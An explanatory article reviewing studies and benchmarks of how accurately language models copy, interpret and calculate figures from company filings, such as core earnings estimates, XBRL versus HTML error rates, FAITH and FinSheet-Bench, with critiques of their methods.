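A model can have the right definition in its instructions and still apply a different one. Investors often want to know a company's "core earnings", the profit from its main business that is likely to continue, excluding one-off gains and losses. Official accounting rules don't define this measure, so analysts have to work it out from the 10-K.

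In *Scaling Core Earnings Measurement With Large Language Models*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, business school professors Matthew Shaffer and Charles Wang describe how they tried to automate the estimation of core earnings with GPT-4o. In what they call the "lazy analyst" approach, they first gave the model a definition of core earnings and the text of a 10-K, and told it to estimate the figure and show its work.

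GPT-4o typically adjusted for three costs that come back every year: interest, pay in the form of company stock, and depreciation and amortisation, which spread the cost of assets over their useful lives. Suppose a company has net income of $20 million after these expenses:

| Expense | $ million | Recurring? |
|---|---:|---|
| Interest | 8 | Yes |
| Stock pay | 5 | Yes |
| Depreciation and amortisation | 12 | Yes |
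| Write-down of a closed factory | 10 | No |

Ignoring tax, its core earnings are 20 + 10, or $30 million. A model that also adds back the recurring costs gets 20 + 10 + 8 + 5 + 12, or $55 million. A check for copying or calculation errors would miss this mistake, because every figure in the sum is real and the arithmetic is correct.

Shaffer and Wang think the model was imitating analyses of EBITDA, which leave out interest and depreciation and are common in training text. This was in effect a terminology error, although the definition the model ignored was in the instructions rather than the filing. The professors noticed the error because they teach the subject, and they warn that the answers were fluent enough to convince other readers.

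Shaffer and Wang then replaced the single request with three steps. The model first searched the 10-K for unusual expenses and losses, then searched it again for unusual income and gains, and finally listed the items and combined them into an adjusted earnings figure. The results now looked sound to them.

No official core earnings figure exists to compare the model's estimates with, so the researchers used statistical checks. Adjustments for genuine one-off items shouldn't repeat from year to year. Under the first approach, the adjustments did repeat, and the model's core earnings were well above net income on average. With the three steps, the adjustments in one year had no correlation with those in the next. The resulting measure was also steadier than net income and better at predicting future net income and explaining share prices.

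These checks work on averages and can't confirm the figure for any one company. GPT-4o's training data also covered the years in the study, so it may have included information about how some companies fared later. Shaffer and Wang think this is unlikely to explain the improvement but can't rule it out.

It is also unclear which part of the new instructions helped. They split the work into three smaller steps, but they also left out that the unusual items would be used to calculate an earnings measure. If the phrase "core earnings" led the model towards EBITDA, omitting it may have mattered as much as adding the steps. Keeping the three steps and mentioning core earnings in each would test this.

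### Which revenue?

In the core-earnings study, the user supplied a definition, but most people who ask about a company's revenue don't say which of several possible figures they mean.

Björn Fastabend runs the unit that collects XBRL data at BaFin, the German financial regulator. In *When AI Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (2026), he describes loading three years of SEC XBRL data for 100 companies into a database and asking a language model five times which companies had higher revenue but lower net income in 2024. The model gave five different answers.

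The figures in the answers matched the database, so the model hadn't invented them. Fastabend found that the US taxonomy has 80 concepts related to revenue and concluded that the model was picking a different one each time. Companies don't all report their sales under the same concept, so a search for one concept can miss companies that use another.

Fastabend then added software that chooses a concept from the wording of the question, and repeated questions produced the same result. He has no background in finance and didn't verify that the result was correct, so the software could have chosen the same wrong concept each time.

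XBRL International published the article, and Fastabend sits on its board, so both have an interest in promoting the format. But the experiment does little to promote it, because the model had the tags all along. Ten months earlier, Turner had written that identifying a fact becomes trivial once a model has the tags. The tags do identify each figure, but they don't indicate which of 80 concepts a user means by "revenue".

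Turner asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, how much Amazon spends on research and development, a figure Amazon doesn't disclose. Perplexity gave either an outside estimate or the amount for a broader item such as "Technology and Infrastructure". Using the broader item is a terminology error because it treats Amazon's label as if it meant only research and development.

Dai and colleagues tested more systematically whether models notice missing information. They removed a necessary fact from exam questions, such as which accounting standard applies. The standard can change the answer, since some development costs count as an asset under international rules but as an immediate expense under US ones.

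The paper's abstract reports consistent drops in performance when information is missing, but the detailed results are mixed. On the English questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 models fell from 83.8% to 79.2%, while its open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B, rose from 78.4% to 89.1%. All five general-purpose models did better on the altered concept questions than on the originals. That doesn't necessarily mean they understood the concepts better, because a model can flag missing information without being able to solve the complete problem.

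*FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) tests most directly how current models handle ambiguous financial terms. It has 173 questions, 53 in English and 120 in Chinese, and each has at least two answers that a company's filings support. Workday's operating income, for example, grew by 126.8% in one year under GAAP but by 26% on the company's adjusted measure. Meta's operating income for 2023 was $46.75 billion for the whole company and $62.87 billion for the division that includes Facebook and Instagram.

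Each question has one intended meaning. In one version of the test, the model gets a passage containing both figures and has to answer without being told the meaning. In another, it can first ask yes-or-no questions of a simulated user who knows the meaning. In a third, it gets the meaning along with the passage.

| Model | Questions | Passage only | Can ask the user | Meaning supplied |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
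| GPT-4o | 173 | 12.1% | 4.6% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5 | 173 | 6.4% | 20.2% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 173 | 35.8% | 28.9% | 91.9% |
| GPT-5.6 | 50 | 36.0% | 30.0% | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50 | 6.0% | 30.0% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50 | 46.0% | 44.0% | – |
| People with finance knowledge | 50 | – | 30.0% | – |

The models nearly always find the right figure when the user specifies which one they want. For example, they rarely confuse GAAP profit with adjusted profit when the request names one of them.

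The low scores in the other columns don't show how often a model would misread an ordinary question, because the test includes only questions whose intended meaning is hard to guess. To build the test, the researchers had a model attempt each question ten times without being told the intended meaning, and they threw out any question it answered correctly at least twice.

Some of the intended meanings are also debatable. The benchmark treats the division's profit as the natural reading of "Meta Platforms' operating income", although most people would mean the whole company's. For a question about General Electric's revenue, it accepts both the $67.95 billion total and the $26.79 billion from sales that the company records at a single point in time, but few users would mean the second without saying so.

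Being able to ask clarifying questions didn't help most models, even though their questions usually touched on the right kind of ambiguity. GPT-5's questions did so 86% of the time, but it still answered only 20.2% of the test questions correctly. In 87% of its errors, GPT-4o asked for more detail, such as the exact period, after the user had already answered its questions. These errors come more from failing to finish the conversation than from misunderstanding a term.

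Wang, Kwok and colleagues also count a model's clarifying question as imprecise if it is mainly about the period instead of the accounting measure or the part of the company. But the Meta question doesn't name a year, so it is sensible to clarify the period.

People didn't find the task easy either. Two annotators with finance knowledge got 30% right when they could ask only one yes-or-no question each time. In a separate exercise, five people saw only the questions and passages and wrote down the answer they would put in an answer key. They noticed a second defensible answer less than 8% of the time, and they chose the meaning the benchmark treats as obvious 66% of the time.

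Given only the passage, GPT-4o gave the "obvious" figure 37.0% of the time and the intended one 12.1% of the time. If the benchmark's key had contained the obvious figures, the same answers would have scored about three times as high. This matters for every test with a single accepted answer. Daloopa's looser questions had the same weakness in reverse.

Questions about how a company defines a measure, such as whether profit is GAAP or adjusted, were the harder of the two large categories for GPT-5. It got 13% right when it could ask. The seven newer models in the smaller trial, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, got between 26% and 42%. That trial had only 19 questions of this kind, so the gaps between these seven mean little.

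## How accurately do models copy figures from company reports?

In a test on 5,000 annual reports, a language model got between 9% and 18% of the figures wrong, depending on the file format. The model had to find the one measure a user asked for, such as total assets, and return the number unchanged. That ought to be easier than deciding which of 80 revenue concepts a user has in mind.

### 5,000 annual reports in three formats

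Marcelo Farr, William Johnson, Ariel Markelevich and Alexis Montecinos tested this in a 2025 paper, first titled *AI determinants of success and failure* and now *Can AI be trusted with financial data?* They took a random sample of reports that companies filed with the SEC between 2014 and 2023 and asked the model for 26 measures from the main financial statements and the notes. They gave it the reports as plain text, as HTML (the web-page format, which keeps table layouts) and as XBRL data.

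In July 2025 Markelevich described the model only as an "untrained LLM", presumably meaning a general-purpose model with no extra training for the task.

The table below combines overall error rates from Lugo's *XBRL Cuts AI Errors in Reading Company Filings, Study Finds* with more detailed rates from Markelevich's summary. The last row is the total minus scale errors.

| Error rate | Plain text | HTML | XBRL |
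|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All figures | 18.24% | 15.75% | 9.19% |
| Figures from the main statements | 16.99% | 14.70% | 9.46% |
| Figures from the notes | 29.19% | 28.45% | 7.37% |
| Scale errors | 8.16% | 5.81% | 0.11% |
| All errors except scale errors | 10.08% | 9.94% | 9.08% |

The two sets of rates appeared months apart and under different titles, so they may come from different versions of the paper, but they are compatible. Each overall rate is consistent with 8% to 13% of the figures, or about two or three of the 26 measures, coming from the notes. Markelevich's remark that about half of the errors were scale errors fits less well, since the share is 45% for plain text (8.16 / 18.24) and 37% for HTML.

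XBRL's advantage is much smaller in the last row. Scale errors account for 8.05 points of the 9.05-percentage-point gap between plain text and XBRL, and for 5.70 points of the 6.56-point gap between HTML and XBRL. This assumes that the researchers put each wrong answer into only one category.

Markelevich told Lugo that XBRL requires amounts in whole dollars, which helps with scale. Marlow Tools' net sales, printed as 150,000 under the heading "$ in thousands", would be 150000000 in XBRL. A person would probably notice if a company with hundreds of shops appeared to have sales of $150,000, but a program filling a database with up to 130,000 figures might not.

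XBRL also cut the error rate in the notes by about three-quarters. A figure such as current income tax expense may be dozens of pages after the income statement, so a tag probably helps the model find it as well as read it. If scale errors are equally common in the notes and the main statements, XBRL did not reduce other errors in the main statements, such as choosing the wrong row or year. On that assumption, the model made these other errors on 8.8% of main-statement figures in plain text, 8.9% in HTML and 9.4% in XBRL.

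Some of the remaining errors may come from the data used to check the model's answers. Markelevich writes that the researchers used commercial databases, apparently as the answer key. Such databases often rearrange companies' accounts into standard categories, so a figure copied correctly from the report could differ from the one in the database. Such mismatches would affect all three formats about equally, which is roughly the pattern in the last row. But the model also made many real mistakes. Lugo mentions wrong figures and confused line items as well as misread scales.

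At these rates, a full set of 26 measures for one company would contain about four errors on average with HTML and two or three with XBRL.

Lugo reports hallucination rates of under 2% when the model had the filing. The researchers evidently counted misread figures separately. The broader definition used here also counts a figure at the wrong scale as a hallucination, so the low rate is reassuring about invented numbers but not about unsupported answers in general. Invented numbers may also be easier to catch, since a reader who searches the filing for one will find nothing.

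The model made more mistakes with larger companies and with those that had more business divisions, regions or complex accounting. A complex report contains more numbers that resemble the right one. Reporting scale may also contribute, because some small companies report in whole dollars, so a model that ignores the scale still gets their figures right. If so, the gap between large and small companies should narrow with XBRL data.

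The researchers later repeated the analysis with a newer version of Google's Gemini. Markelevich told Lugo in March 2026 that the newer version made more mistakes in some areas, especially with HTML, and concluded that newer models are not necessarily better. But it may still have made fewer mistakes overall, and the instructions may have suited the older model better. Google has since replaced the models it offered at the time, so the rerun doesn't measure how well current ones copy figures.

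The people publicising the study have a stake in XBRL. A biography published by XBRL US (2025) describes Markelevich as working with companies and regulators to put XBRL into use. XBRL International's *With AI, structured data wins the day* (2025) presented the results as confirming what the XBRL community already knew. The evidence on scale errors and notes does support their claims. A researcher without that stake might have paid more attention to the 9% of figures that the model got wrong even with the tags.

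*MultiFinBen* (Peng, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a large collection of financial tests in five languages, includes one that requires models to find the numbers in Greek annual reports and sort them by type. GPT-4o scored 9.2 out of 100 and Llama 3.1 70B scored 46.3. Plutus-8B, a much smaller model trained on Greek financial material, scored 70.1. GPT-4o's low score probably has little to do with its command of Greek, since it scored 78.2 on Greek exam questions in the same collection. It may have misunderstood the categories or returned its answers in a form that the scorer didn't accept.

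### Figures recalled from memory

When a user asks about a company without attaching a document, the model may answer from memory. *Beyond the Reported Cutoff* (Shah, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested this memory with 197,011 questions, each asking for a named company's revenue in a given financial year. The questions covered 17,621 US-listed companies and the years 1980 to 2022.

Shah and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it was within 10% of the true figure. They called any other number a hallucination, which again differs from the definition used here, because there was no source document to contradict. They recorded failures to give a number separately. With a 10% tolerance, some figures from the wrong period count as correct, but they found the same patterns with other thresholds.

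Models recalled figures from recent years much better than figures from earlier ones. Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from 2024, was correct for 54.17% of companies in 2017 but 6.32% in 1995, even though the SEC's public database has covered all listed US companies since 1995. Accuracy dipped again for 2021 and 2022. Shah and colleagues don't explain the dip, but it may be because less had been written about those years by the time the models' training data was collected.

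Company size also mattered. The researchers estimated how the odds of each outcome changed with a company's market value, the total price of its shares, after adjusting for the year. Their estimates are logarithms, so a coefficient of 0.9209 multiplies the odds by e^0.9209, or about 2.5. The table converts the estimates into the change in odds for a company worth ten times as much as another.

| Model | Odds of a correct answer | Odds of a wrong number |
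|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 8B | × 2.9 | × 1.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | × 2.7 | × 1.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | × 3.6 | × 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | × 2.5 | × 1.1 |

If GPT-4o had a 50% chance of correctly stating the revenue of a $1 billion company, its chance for a $10 billion company would be about 72%.

Correct answers and wrong numbers both become more likely, which can happen if the model declines to answer less often. Familiar names apparently made the models more likely to answer questions about large companies, whether or not they could recall the figure. The same pattern appears for recent years. Users therefore can't assume that a confident answer about a famous company is correct.

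Recall was also better for companies whose shares were popular on Robinhood, a trading app, and for those whose filings were opened more often or were easier to read. Shah and colleagues tested each characteristic on its own, and large companies tend to be more popular, so the popularity result may partly reflect company size. The researchers report similar results for GPT-4.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a smaller sample.

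When Farr and colleagues gave their model the filing, company size had the opposite effect, and the model made more mistakes with larger companies. This suggests that it wasn't answering mostly from memory, because larger companies should then have been easier.

Models from 2026 still need the document to answer specific questions about it. In *AI can't read an investor deck*, Chauhan, Sinha and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 25 questions about financial documents without showing them the documents. GPT-5.4 and Claude each got one right and Gemini got none. Most of the questions were about details that few people would repeat elsewhere, so we can't infer from these results whether recall of widely published figures, such as annual revenue, has improved since GPT-4o.

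Many chatbots now search the web instead of relying on memory, but they may copy figures from a poor source. In the 500-question test described earlier, Daloopa found that ChatGPT could locate and read SEC filings but still took some figures from blogs and news articles. Daloopa also found that several systems calculated measures that companies had already reported, which adds a chance of error. For instance, a model that calculates Marlow's gross profit by subtracting its costs from its sales must read two figures correctly instead of one.

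Daloopa has published two versions of its results. ChatGPT's exact-match score is 64.2% in the first and 63.8% in the second. In the second version, its score rises to 77.8% when answers within 1% of the correct figure are accepted, and to 83.1% when the tolerance is 5%. If the second version's three scores cover the same questions, about 14% of ChatGPT's answers missed the exact figure by no more than 1%, and many of these errors were probably harmless rounding.

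### Scans and charts

Companies publish some figures in slides, charts and scanned pages, and a model has to recognise the characters in these images before it can copy a number. Two of the tests in *MultiFinBen* measure this step. Models had to convert page images into HTML, with 7,961 images from SEC filings and 13,845 from Spanish-language regulatory documents from Peru.

Peng and colleagues scored the output by how much its wording overlapped with a reference version. GPT-4o scored 78.6 out of 100 on the Spanish pages but 21.4 on the English ones. The other models that produced usable output scored under 13 on both.

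GPT-4o scored almost four times as well on the Spanish pages as on the English ones. The difference may come from how the reference versions were made, since GPT-4o is unlikely to read Spanish that much better than English. For the Spanish pages, the researchers used the output of character-recognition software as the reference, so GPT-4o was compared with another program's reading. For the English pages, a program paired each image with the piece of the original HTML that seemed closest in meaning. If the program picked the wrong piece, even a perfect transcription would score badly.

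Word overlap is also a poor measure of whether the numbers are right. Suppose a page of Marlow's report has 400 words and figures, and a model turns 87,000 into 78,000. The model would still score 99.75. If it instead swapped the figures for fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025, its score would not drop at all, because word overlap doesn't depend on word order.

A third test in the collection is closer to what an analyst needs. It has 450 questions about images of tables, such as what a cell contains or which of two values is larger. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a small open-weight model, scored 74.9 and Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 60.9. GPT-4o's average across the three image tests implies a score of about 67. These models date from 2024 and 2025.

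Chauhan and colleagues, who work for Mercor, tested newer models on 25 tasks that use earnings reports, investor presentations, fee schedules and similar documents. Mercor sells data for training AI models, so it has a commercial interest in showing what models can't yet do. In each task, a model must find certain numbers and calculate something from them, such as a margin or a growth rate. The models did every task twice, once with an image of the page and once with the information typed out.

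| Model | Text | Image |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72% | 56% |

One task is to find the gap in dollars between two trend lines at a certain point on a share price chart. All three models correctly answered $4.00 when given the text. When given the image, Gemini was right again, Claude measured from the wrong point and answered $2.00, and GPT-5.4 answered $4.30, just outside the permitted tolerance. GPT-5.4's answer would have passed under the 10% tolerance that Shah and colleagues allowed.

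Chauhan and colleagues conclude that reading images is a bottleneck for every leading model. The direction is believable, but the sample is very small. With images, Gemini and GPT-5.4 each lost a net four tasks and Claude lost five. Even if no model gained any tasks from the images, a difference of four would arise by chance about one time in eight, and a difference of five about one time in sixteen. All three models did worse, which strengthens the case somewhat, but they were tested on the same 25 tasks.

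The text version may also have been easier because someone had to choose what to type out, and may have left out some of the misleading numbers on the page. A fairer comparison would use a transcription of every label and number, to separate trouble reading the image from trouble choosing among the numbers in it.

The models failed on 20% to 28% of the tasks even when they were given the typed text. Chauhan and colleagues attribute some of these failures to doing the wrong calculation, such as working out an absolute change when the question asked for a percentage. The image scores of 56% to 64% therefore understate how often the models read the page correctly.

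### Earnings calls

Companies also report figures on earnings calls, where managers present the quarter's results and take questions from analysts. Their answers are hard to process with fixed rules because the phrasing varies so much. *Towards reducing hallucination in extracting information from financial reports* (2023) describes an early attempt to use language models for the question-and-answer part of these calls, combining retrieval with metadata about each document to reduce hallucinated answers.

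Metadata such as the company's name and the quarter is useful because transcripts closely resemble each other. If an analyst asks about margins every quarter, a search for "gross margin" will find passages from many calls, and the transcript's label may be the only way to tell which one is right.

More recent tests start from the recording itself. *MultiFinBen* includes 22,208 short clips from earnings calls, totaling 87 hours. GPT-4o and Whisper-V3, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, both scored 97.9 on transcribing them. The scores appear to be 100 minus the percentage of words wrong, which would mean about two mistakes in every hundred words. As with the scanned pages, the measure treats all words alike, so hearing "fifteen million" as "fifty million" counts as one wrong word, the same as hearing "a" instead of "the".

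Scores for summarising the calls were far lower. On 64 long recordings, GPT-4o did best, with 13.2 out of 100 for overlap with a reference summary. On a separate set of 495 written transcripts, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B both scored zero. A true zero would mean that their summaries shared no words with the references, which is hard to believe of two English texts about the same call. The zeros more likely reflect the output format or how the researchers rescaled the scores. Even a believable score would be weak evidence of whether the figures were right, since a good summary in different words can score badly and a copied sentence with one wrong digit can score well.

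### Omissions and additions in summaries

William Grieser, Anthony Cookson, Maryam Fathollahi and Eshwar Venugopal take a more direct approach in *LLMs and Systematic Measurement Error* (revised July 2026). According to LeCompte, in *Distortion/Bias in LLM Summaries of Text*, they study errors of omission, where a model drops something from the source, and errors of injection, where it adds something. They had GPT-4o-mini, Grok-3-mini, Phi-4 and Llama 3.3 70B summarise earnings calls and the risk sections of 10-Ks from 2005 to 2024 for companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies.

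Omissions and additions can both be expressed as proportions. Suppose a release from Marlow contains ten facts and a model's summary states eight, of which seven are in the release. The summary has omitted three of the ten facts, or 30%, and one of its eight statements, or 12.5%, is an addition. A wrong figure counts as both an omission and an addition. If the summary misstates net sales as $150,000, for example, it omits the true figure and adds a false one.

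An addition is usually a mistake, but an omission may not be, because a summary has to leave things out. Whether an omission matters depends on the reader. Someone deciding whether to lend to Marlow needs to know about the $3 million operating loss, while someone studying the size of the tool market may need only the sales figure. Any measured omission rate therefore depends on someone's judgement of what the summary should have included.

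The word "systematic" in the paper's title points to a problem for researchers who turn thousands of reports into data. If a model drops more facts from some kinds of company than from others, the mistakes don't cancel out in averages. Random omissions tend to cancel out, although they still obscure the relationship between, say, a company's risks and its share price.

Suppose two companies each disclose 20 risks, but one describes them at much greater length. If a model keeps 15 from the shorter text and 10 from the longer one, a researcher counting risks in the summaries would conclude that the company with the shorter text is riskier. Additions could also distort the data. A model trained on many risk sections might mention cyberattacks in a summary even when the company didn't, which would make companies look more alike than they are.

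LeCompte asks whether numbers extracted this way are more like new data or a biased filter. People can check this for a particular set of reports by reading a sample of the originals and comparing the model's omission rates for large and small companies, or for long and short texts. An overall accuracy rate would not reveal such a bias, since a model that omits 25% of the facts from every report and one that omits 10% from some and 40% from others can have the same average.

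## How often do models get a calculated figure wrong?

Investors often want figures calculated from the accounts, such as growth rates and margins. To calculate one, a model must find every input, choose the right formula and do the arithmetic. In tests from 2025 and 2026, the error rates of leading models ranged from about 6% on short calculations from annual reports to two-thirds on the hardest questions about spreadsheets.

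### Restoring hidden numbers

In *FAITH*, Zhang and colleagues hid numbers in real sentences from 10-Ks and asked models to restore them. For example, a sentence might report that revenue rose by a hidden amount between 2023 and 2024. The models got the tables from the section where managers discuss the results, the sentence introducing each table, and the sentences just before and after the one with the gap. They also got a hint about whether to give a percentage or an amount. An answer counted as correct if it matched the company's own number, allowing for rounding.

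The test has four types of question, which Marlow Tools' accounts can illustrate:

| Type | What the model must do | Example | Number in main set |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Lookup | Copy one cell | Net sales of $150 million | 1,606 |
| Comparison | Compare one measure across periods or categories | Sales growth of 7.1% | 635 |
| Two variables | Combine two measures | Gross margin of 42% | 135 |
| Several variables | Combine three or more measures, or take several steps | Operating loss of $3 million, from sales and both kinds of cost | 10 |

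For a pilot set, finance experts examined 1,124 numbers from nine companies' reports and found 300 that a reader could work out from the material supplied. For the main set, the researchers replaced the experts with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and kept a number only if all three models marked it as possible to work out. That left 2,406 numbers from 453 large US companies, whose reports supplied 19 tables each on average.

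The researchers then tested 16 models, including the three that had done the sorting. These are some of the results on the main set:

| Model | Overall | Lookup | Comparison | Two variables | Several variables |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.6% | 97.0% | 82.6% | 94.1% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.8% | 94.0% | 96.3% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.2% | 91.1% | 90.4% | 77.8% | 30.0% |
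| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.5% | 47.8% | 49.9% | 43.7% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.0% | 34.7% | 40.9% | 53.3% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.6% | 27.1% | 35.7% | 54.1% | 0.0% |

About two-thirds of the questions are lookups, so the overall score mostly measures copying. On the three question types that involve calculation, Gemini was right about 94% of the time, GPT-4.1 87% and Claude 85%.

Claude's published overall score of 95.6% doesn't match its scores by question type, which average about 92% when weighted by the number of questions of each type. The same calculation reproduces the overall scores of Gemini and GPT-4.1. At least one of Claude's published scores must therefore be wrong, and its lead over Gemini may not be real.

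Most of Gemini's errors were also in units. It gave the right number 97.8% of the time but the right unit, such as a dollar sign, only 93.1% of the time.

Scale errors hurt the weaker models more. Correcting them alone would have raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 37.0% to 57.7%, so they caused about a third of its errors. Something else may also have gone wrong, because the model scored below Llama 3.1 8B, which is older and about a ninth of its size. The 70B model's score for units fell from 95.3% in the pilot to 42.5% in the main set. That drop looks more like a problem with the format of its answers than a failure to understand the tables.

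Zhang and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls steadily as the reasoning gets more complex. The pilot results support this. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 93.9% on lookups to 72.7% on questions with two variables, and Claude's fell from 96.2% to 81.8%. In the main set, however, several models did better on two-variable questions than on lookups. One likely reason is that the answer to a two-variable question is often a percentage, so models can't confuse thousands with millions.

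The two sets also differ in how questions were assigned a type. People chose the types in the pilot. In the main set, each model described its own reasoning, and a question's type is the most common description among the models that answered it correctly. The four types add up to 2,386 questions, 20 short of the total, apparently because no model answered the other 20 correctly. If so, the scores by type leave out the questions every model got wrong.

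### The Mohawk Commons mortgage

One question shows how a model can make a large error with faultless arithmetic. The sentence describes a property fund that bought a 90% interest in a venture for a hidden amount. The venture bought Mohawk Commons, a shopping centre in Schenectady, New York, for $62.1 million. A table in the same report lists the company's share of the centre as 18.1% and its share of the mortgage as $7.2 million. (The company's share is presumably smaller than the fund's because it owns only part of the fund.)

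The fund's stake cost 90% of whatever the mortgage didn't cover, so the calculation has three steps:

1. The whole mortgage is 7.2 / 0.181, or about $39.8 million.
2. The buyers' own money, or equity, is 62.1 − 39.8, or about $22.3 million.
3. The fund's 90% share of that is about $20.1 million.

The figure in the company's sentence is $20.2 million, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro restored it. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 both produced $55.9 million, nearly three times the correct figure, because they took 90% of the building's full price without accounting for the mortgage. Their calculation treated the price of the building as if it were the price of the venture that owned it, in which the stake was sold.

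Gemini found the right method but matched the answer key partly by luck. Zhang and colleagues report that it put the mortgage at $39.7 million, although 7.2 / 0.181 is 39.78. That made the equity $22.4 million and the fund's share $20.2 million. Normal rounding would have given $20.1 million, which the matching rule would reject. The table's figures are too coarse to show which answer is right, since the same calculation gives anything from $19.7 million to $20.4 million depending on how the company rounded them.

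### How far can the hardest type be trusted?

In *FAITH*, the two leading models scored 80% and 90% on calculations with several variables, the hardest type, while weaker models such as Qwen3-8B scored near zero. *FinVerBench* wrongly cites *FAITH* as showing that top models fall from 95.6% on simple lookups to near zero on these calculations, but the 95.6% is Claude's overall score.

Even so, the leaders' scores on this type are very uncertain because they come from only ten questions. Claude got eight right, with a 95% confidence interval, suited to small samples, of about 49% to 94%. Of the pilot's eight such questions, Claude got three right and Gemini six. Over both sets, Gemini solved 15 of 18, Claude 11 and GPT-4.1 six. This suggests that such questions are hard even for good models, though 18 questions are too few to tell how hard.

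Using three of the tested models to choose the questions can remove questions that are difficult for those models. In the pilot, 24 of the 300 questions that the experts called answerable would have failed the unanimity rule. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the main set may be too easy for this reason.

The models can also accept questions that can't be answered from the material supplied. The experts rejected 11 of the 287 pilot questions that all three models had accepted, or 3.8%. If the main set has the same share, about 90 of its questions are unanswerable, and a model could expect to score at most about 96% without lucky guesses.

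The selection doesn't seem to have given the three models much of an advantage over the others. The three models' overall scores differ by about three points or less between the pilot and the main set. GPT-4.1-nano, which wasn't used in the selection, rose from 31.3% to 70.0%.

### Comparisons between years and companies

Jiang and colleagues wrote 7,500 questions for *Fin-RATE*. A third are about a single passage, a third compare companies, and a third follow one company over several years. Some concern business risks and other matters without numbers, so the scores cover more than calculation. The 17 models received the correct passages, so they didn't have to search for them.

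The paper's abstract reports that accuracy dropped by 18.60% when models had to compare years and by 14.35% when they had to compare companies. The detailed results show that these figures are percentage points and that the abstract swaps them. Average accuracy fell from 28.8% on single passages to 10.1% on comparisons between companies, a relative drop of about two-thirds, and to 14.4% on comparisons between years, a relative drop of half. *FinVerBench* repeats the abstract's mistake.

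| | One passage | Between companies | Between years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average of 17 models, correct | 28.8% | 10.1% | 14.4% |
| Fin-R1, correct | 57.5% | 3.3% | 9.7% |
| GPT-5 with web search, correct | 43.0% | 43.6% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 with web search, factual errors | 15.4% | 28.6% | 23.7% |
| Human experts, correct | 92.4% | 82.7% | 85.9% |
| Human experts, factual errors | 0.7% | 2.5% | 1.6% |

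The average doesn't show how much accuracy can vary by kind of question. Fin-R1, a small model trained for finance, did better than any other model on questions about a single passage but very poorly on questions comparing companies. GPT-5 was correct equally often on all three kinds of question.

An answer had to be complete to count as correct, and many of GPT-5's answers marked incorrect were sound but left something out. But GPT-5 also made factual errors at more than ten times the experts' rate on every kind of question, and its error rate nearly doubled when it had to compare companies.

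When asked how a company's revenue was divided between regions, one model found the right percentages, 70% and 65%, but assigned each to the wrong year. Another model invented the figures it needed to calculate a current ratio, which compares the assets a company can soon turn into cash with the bills it must soon pay. The resulting trend was the opposite of the real one.

When a retrieval system chose the passages, GPT-5 did much worse. On 500 sampled questions of each kind, its best results were 26.2% on single passages, 10.8% between companies and 18.8% between years. Retrieval caused most of this drop, because the system often failed to find the passages containing the answer.

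### Calculations across a spreadsheet

Private equity funds, which buy whole companies and later sell them, report to investors in spreadsheets with no standard layout. These files are confidential, so Ravnik, Ličen and colleagues (2026) built 24 artificial ones for *FinSheet-Bench*, based on eight real layouts. They gave each of ten models or model versions about 500 questions and accepted numbers within 5% of the right answer.

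Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 82.4%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 80.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 with 80.2%. The latter two were using their reasoning modes, in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Without it, GPT-5.2 scored 57.7%. The results for these three leaders depended heavily on the type of question:

| Question type | Example | Top three models |
|---|---|---:|
| Lookup | What was this company worth when the fund bought it? | 93.6% |
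| Sorting | List all companies by earnings at purchase | 79.2% |
| Totals, averages and extremes | What was the average company value in each fund? | 76.2% |
| Counting | How many companies has each fund not yet sold? | 66.7% |
| Medians | What is the median ratio of net debt to EBITDA? | 33.3% |

The median question takes far more work than the others because a model has to find or calculate each company's ratio, sort the ratios and pick the middle one. The largest file lists 152 companies in eight funds. The three leading models answered this question correctly in 23 of 69 attempts, and the best single model in 11 of 23.

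Some of these errors may come from the test itself. Ravnik and colleagues converted the spreadsheets to plain text, which removed the colours, borders and merged cells that separate one fund from the next. This may explain why counting was harder than averaging. They also disguised the data by changing most numbers separately by up to 5%. Some ratios may no longer match the figures they were calculated from, so a model that calculated a ratio could get a different answer from one that copied it.

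The largest file was the hardest, with the ten models averaging 48.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 82% on it, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both dropped to 55%. The file had only 22 questions, so that gap is six answers. *FinVerBench* wrongly reports that the best model, which it names as Gemini 2.5 Pro, fell from 82.4% to 48.6%. The 82.4% belongs to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the 48.6% is the ten-model average.

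### How errors build up

A long calculation can fail at any step. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts from the formula *p*ᵗ for the probability that a model gets *t* steps in a row right, where *p* is the probability of getting each step right. The formula assumes that a mistake at one step doesn't affect the chance of a mistake at another. With five steps that are each 98% reliable, the result is 0.98⁵, or 0.904, so about one in ten final answers is wrong.

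| Steps | 95% reliable | 98% reliable | 99.5% reliable |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 95% | 98% | 99.5% |
| 5 | 77% | 90% | 98% |
| 20 | 36% | 67% | 90% |
| 50 | 8% | 36% | 78% |

A model that looks excellent on single lookups can be poor at long calculations, because each step adds a chance of error. A small gain in reliability per step therefore makes much longer calculations possible.

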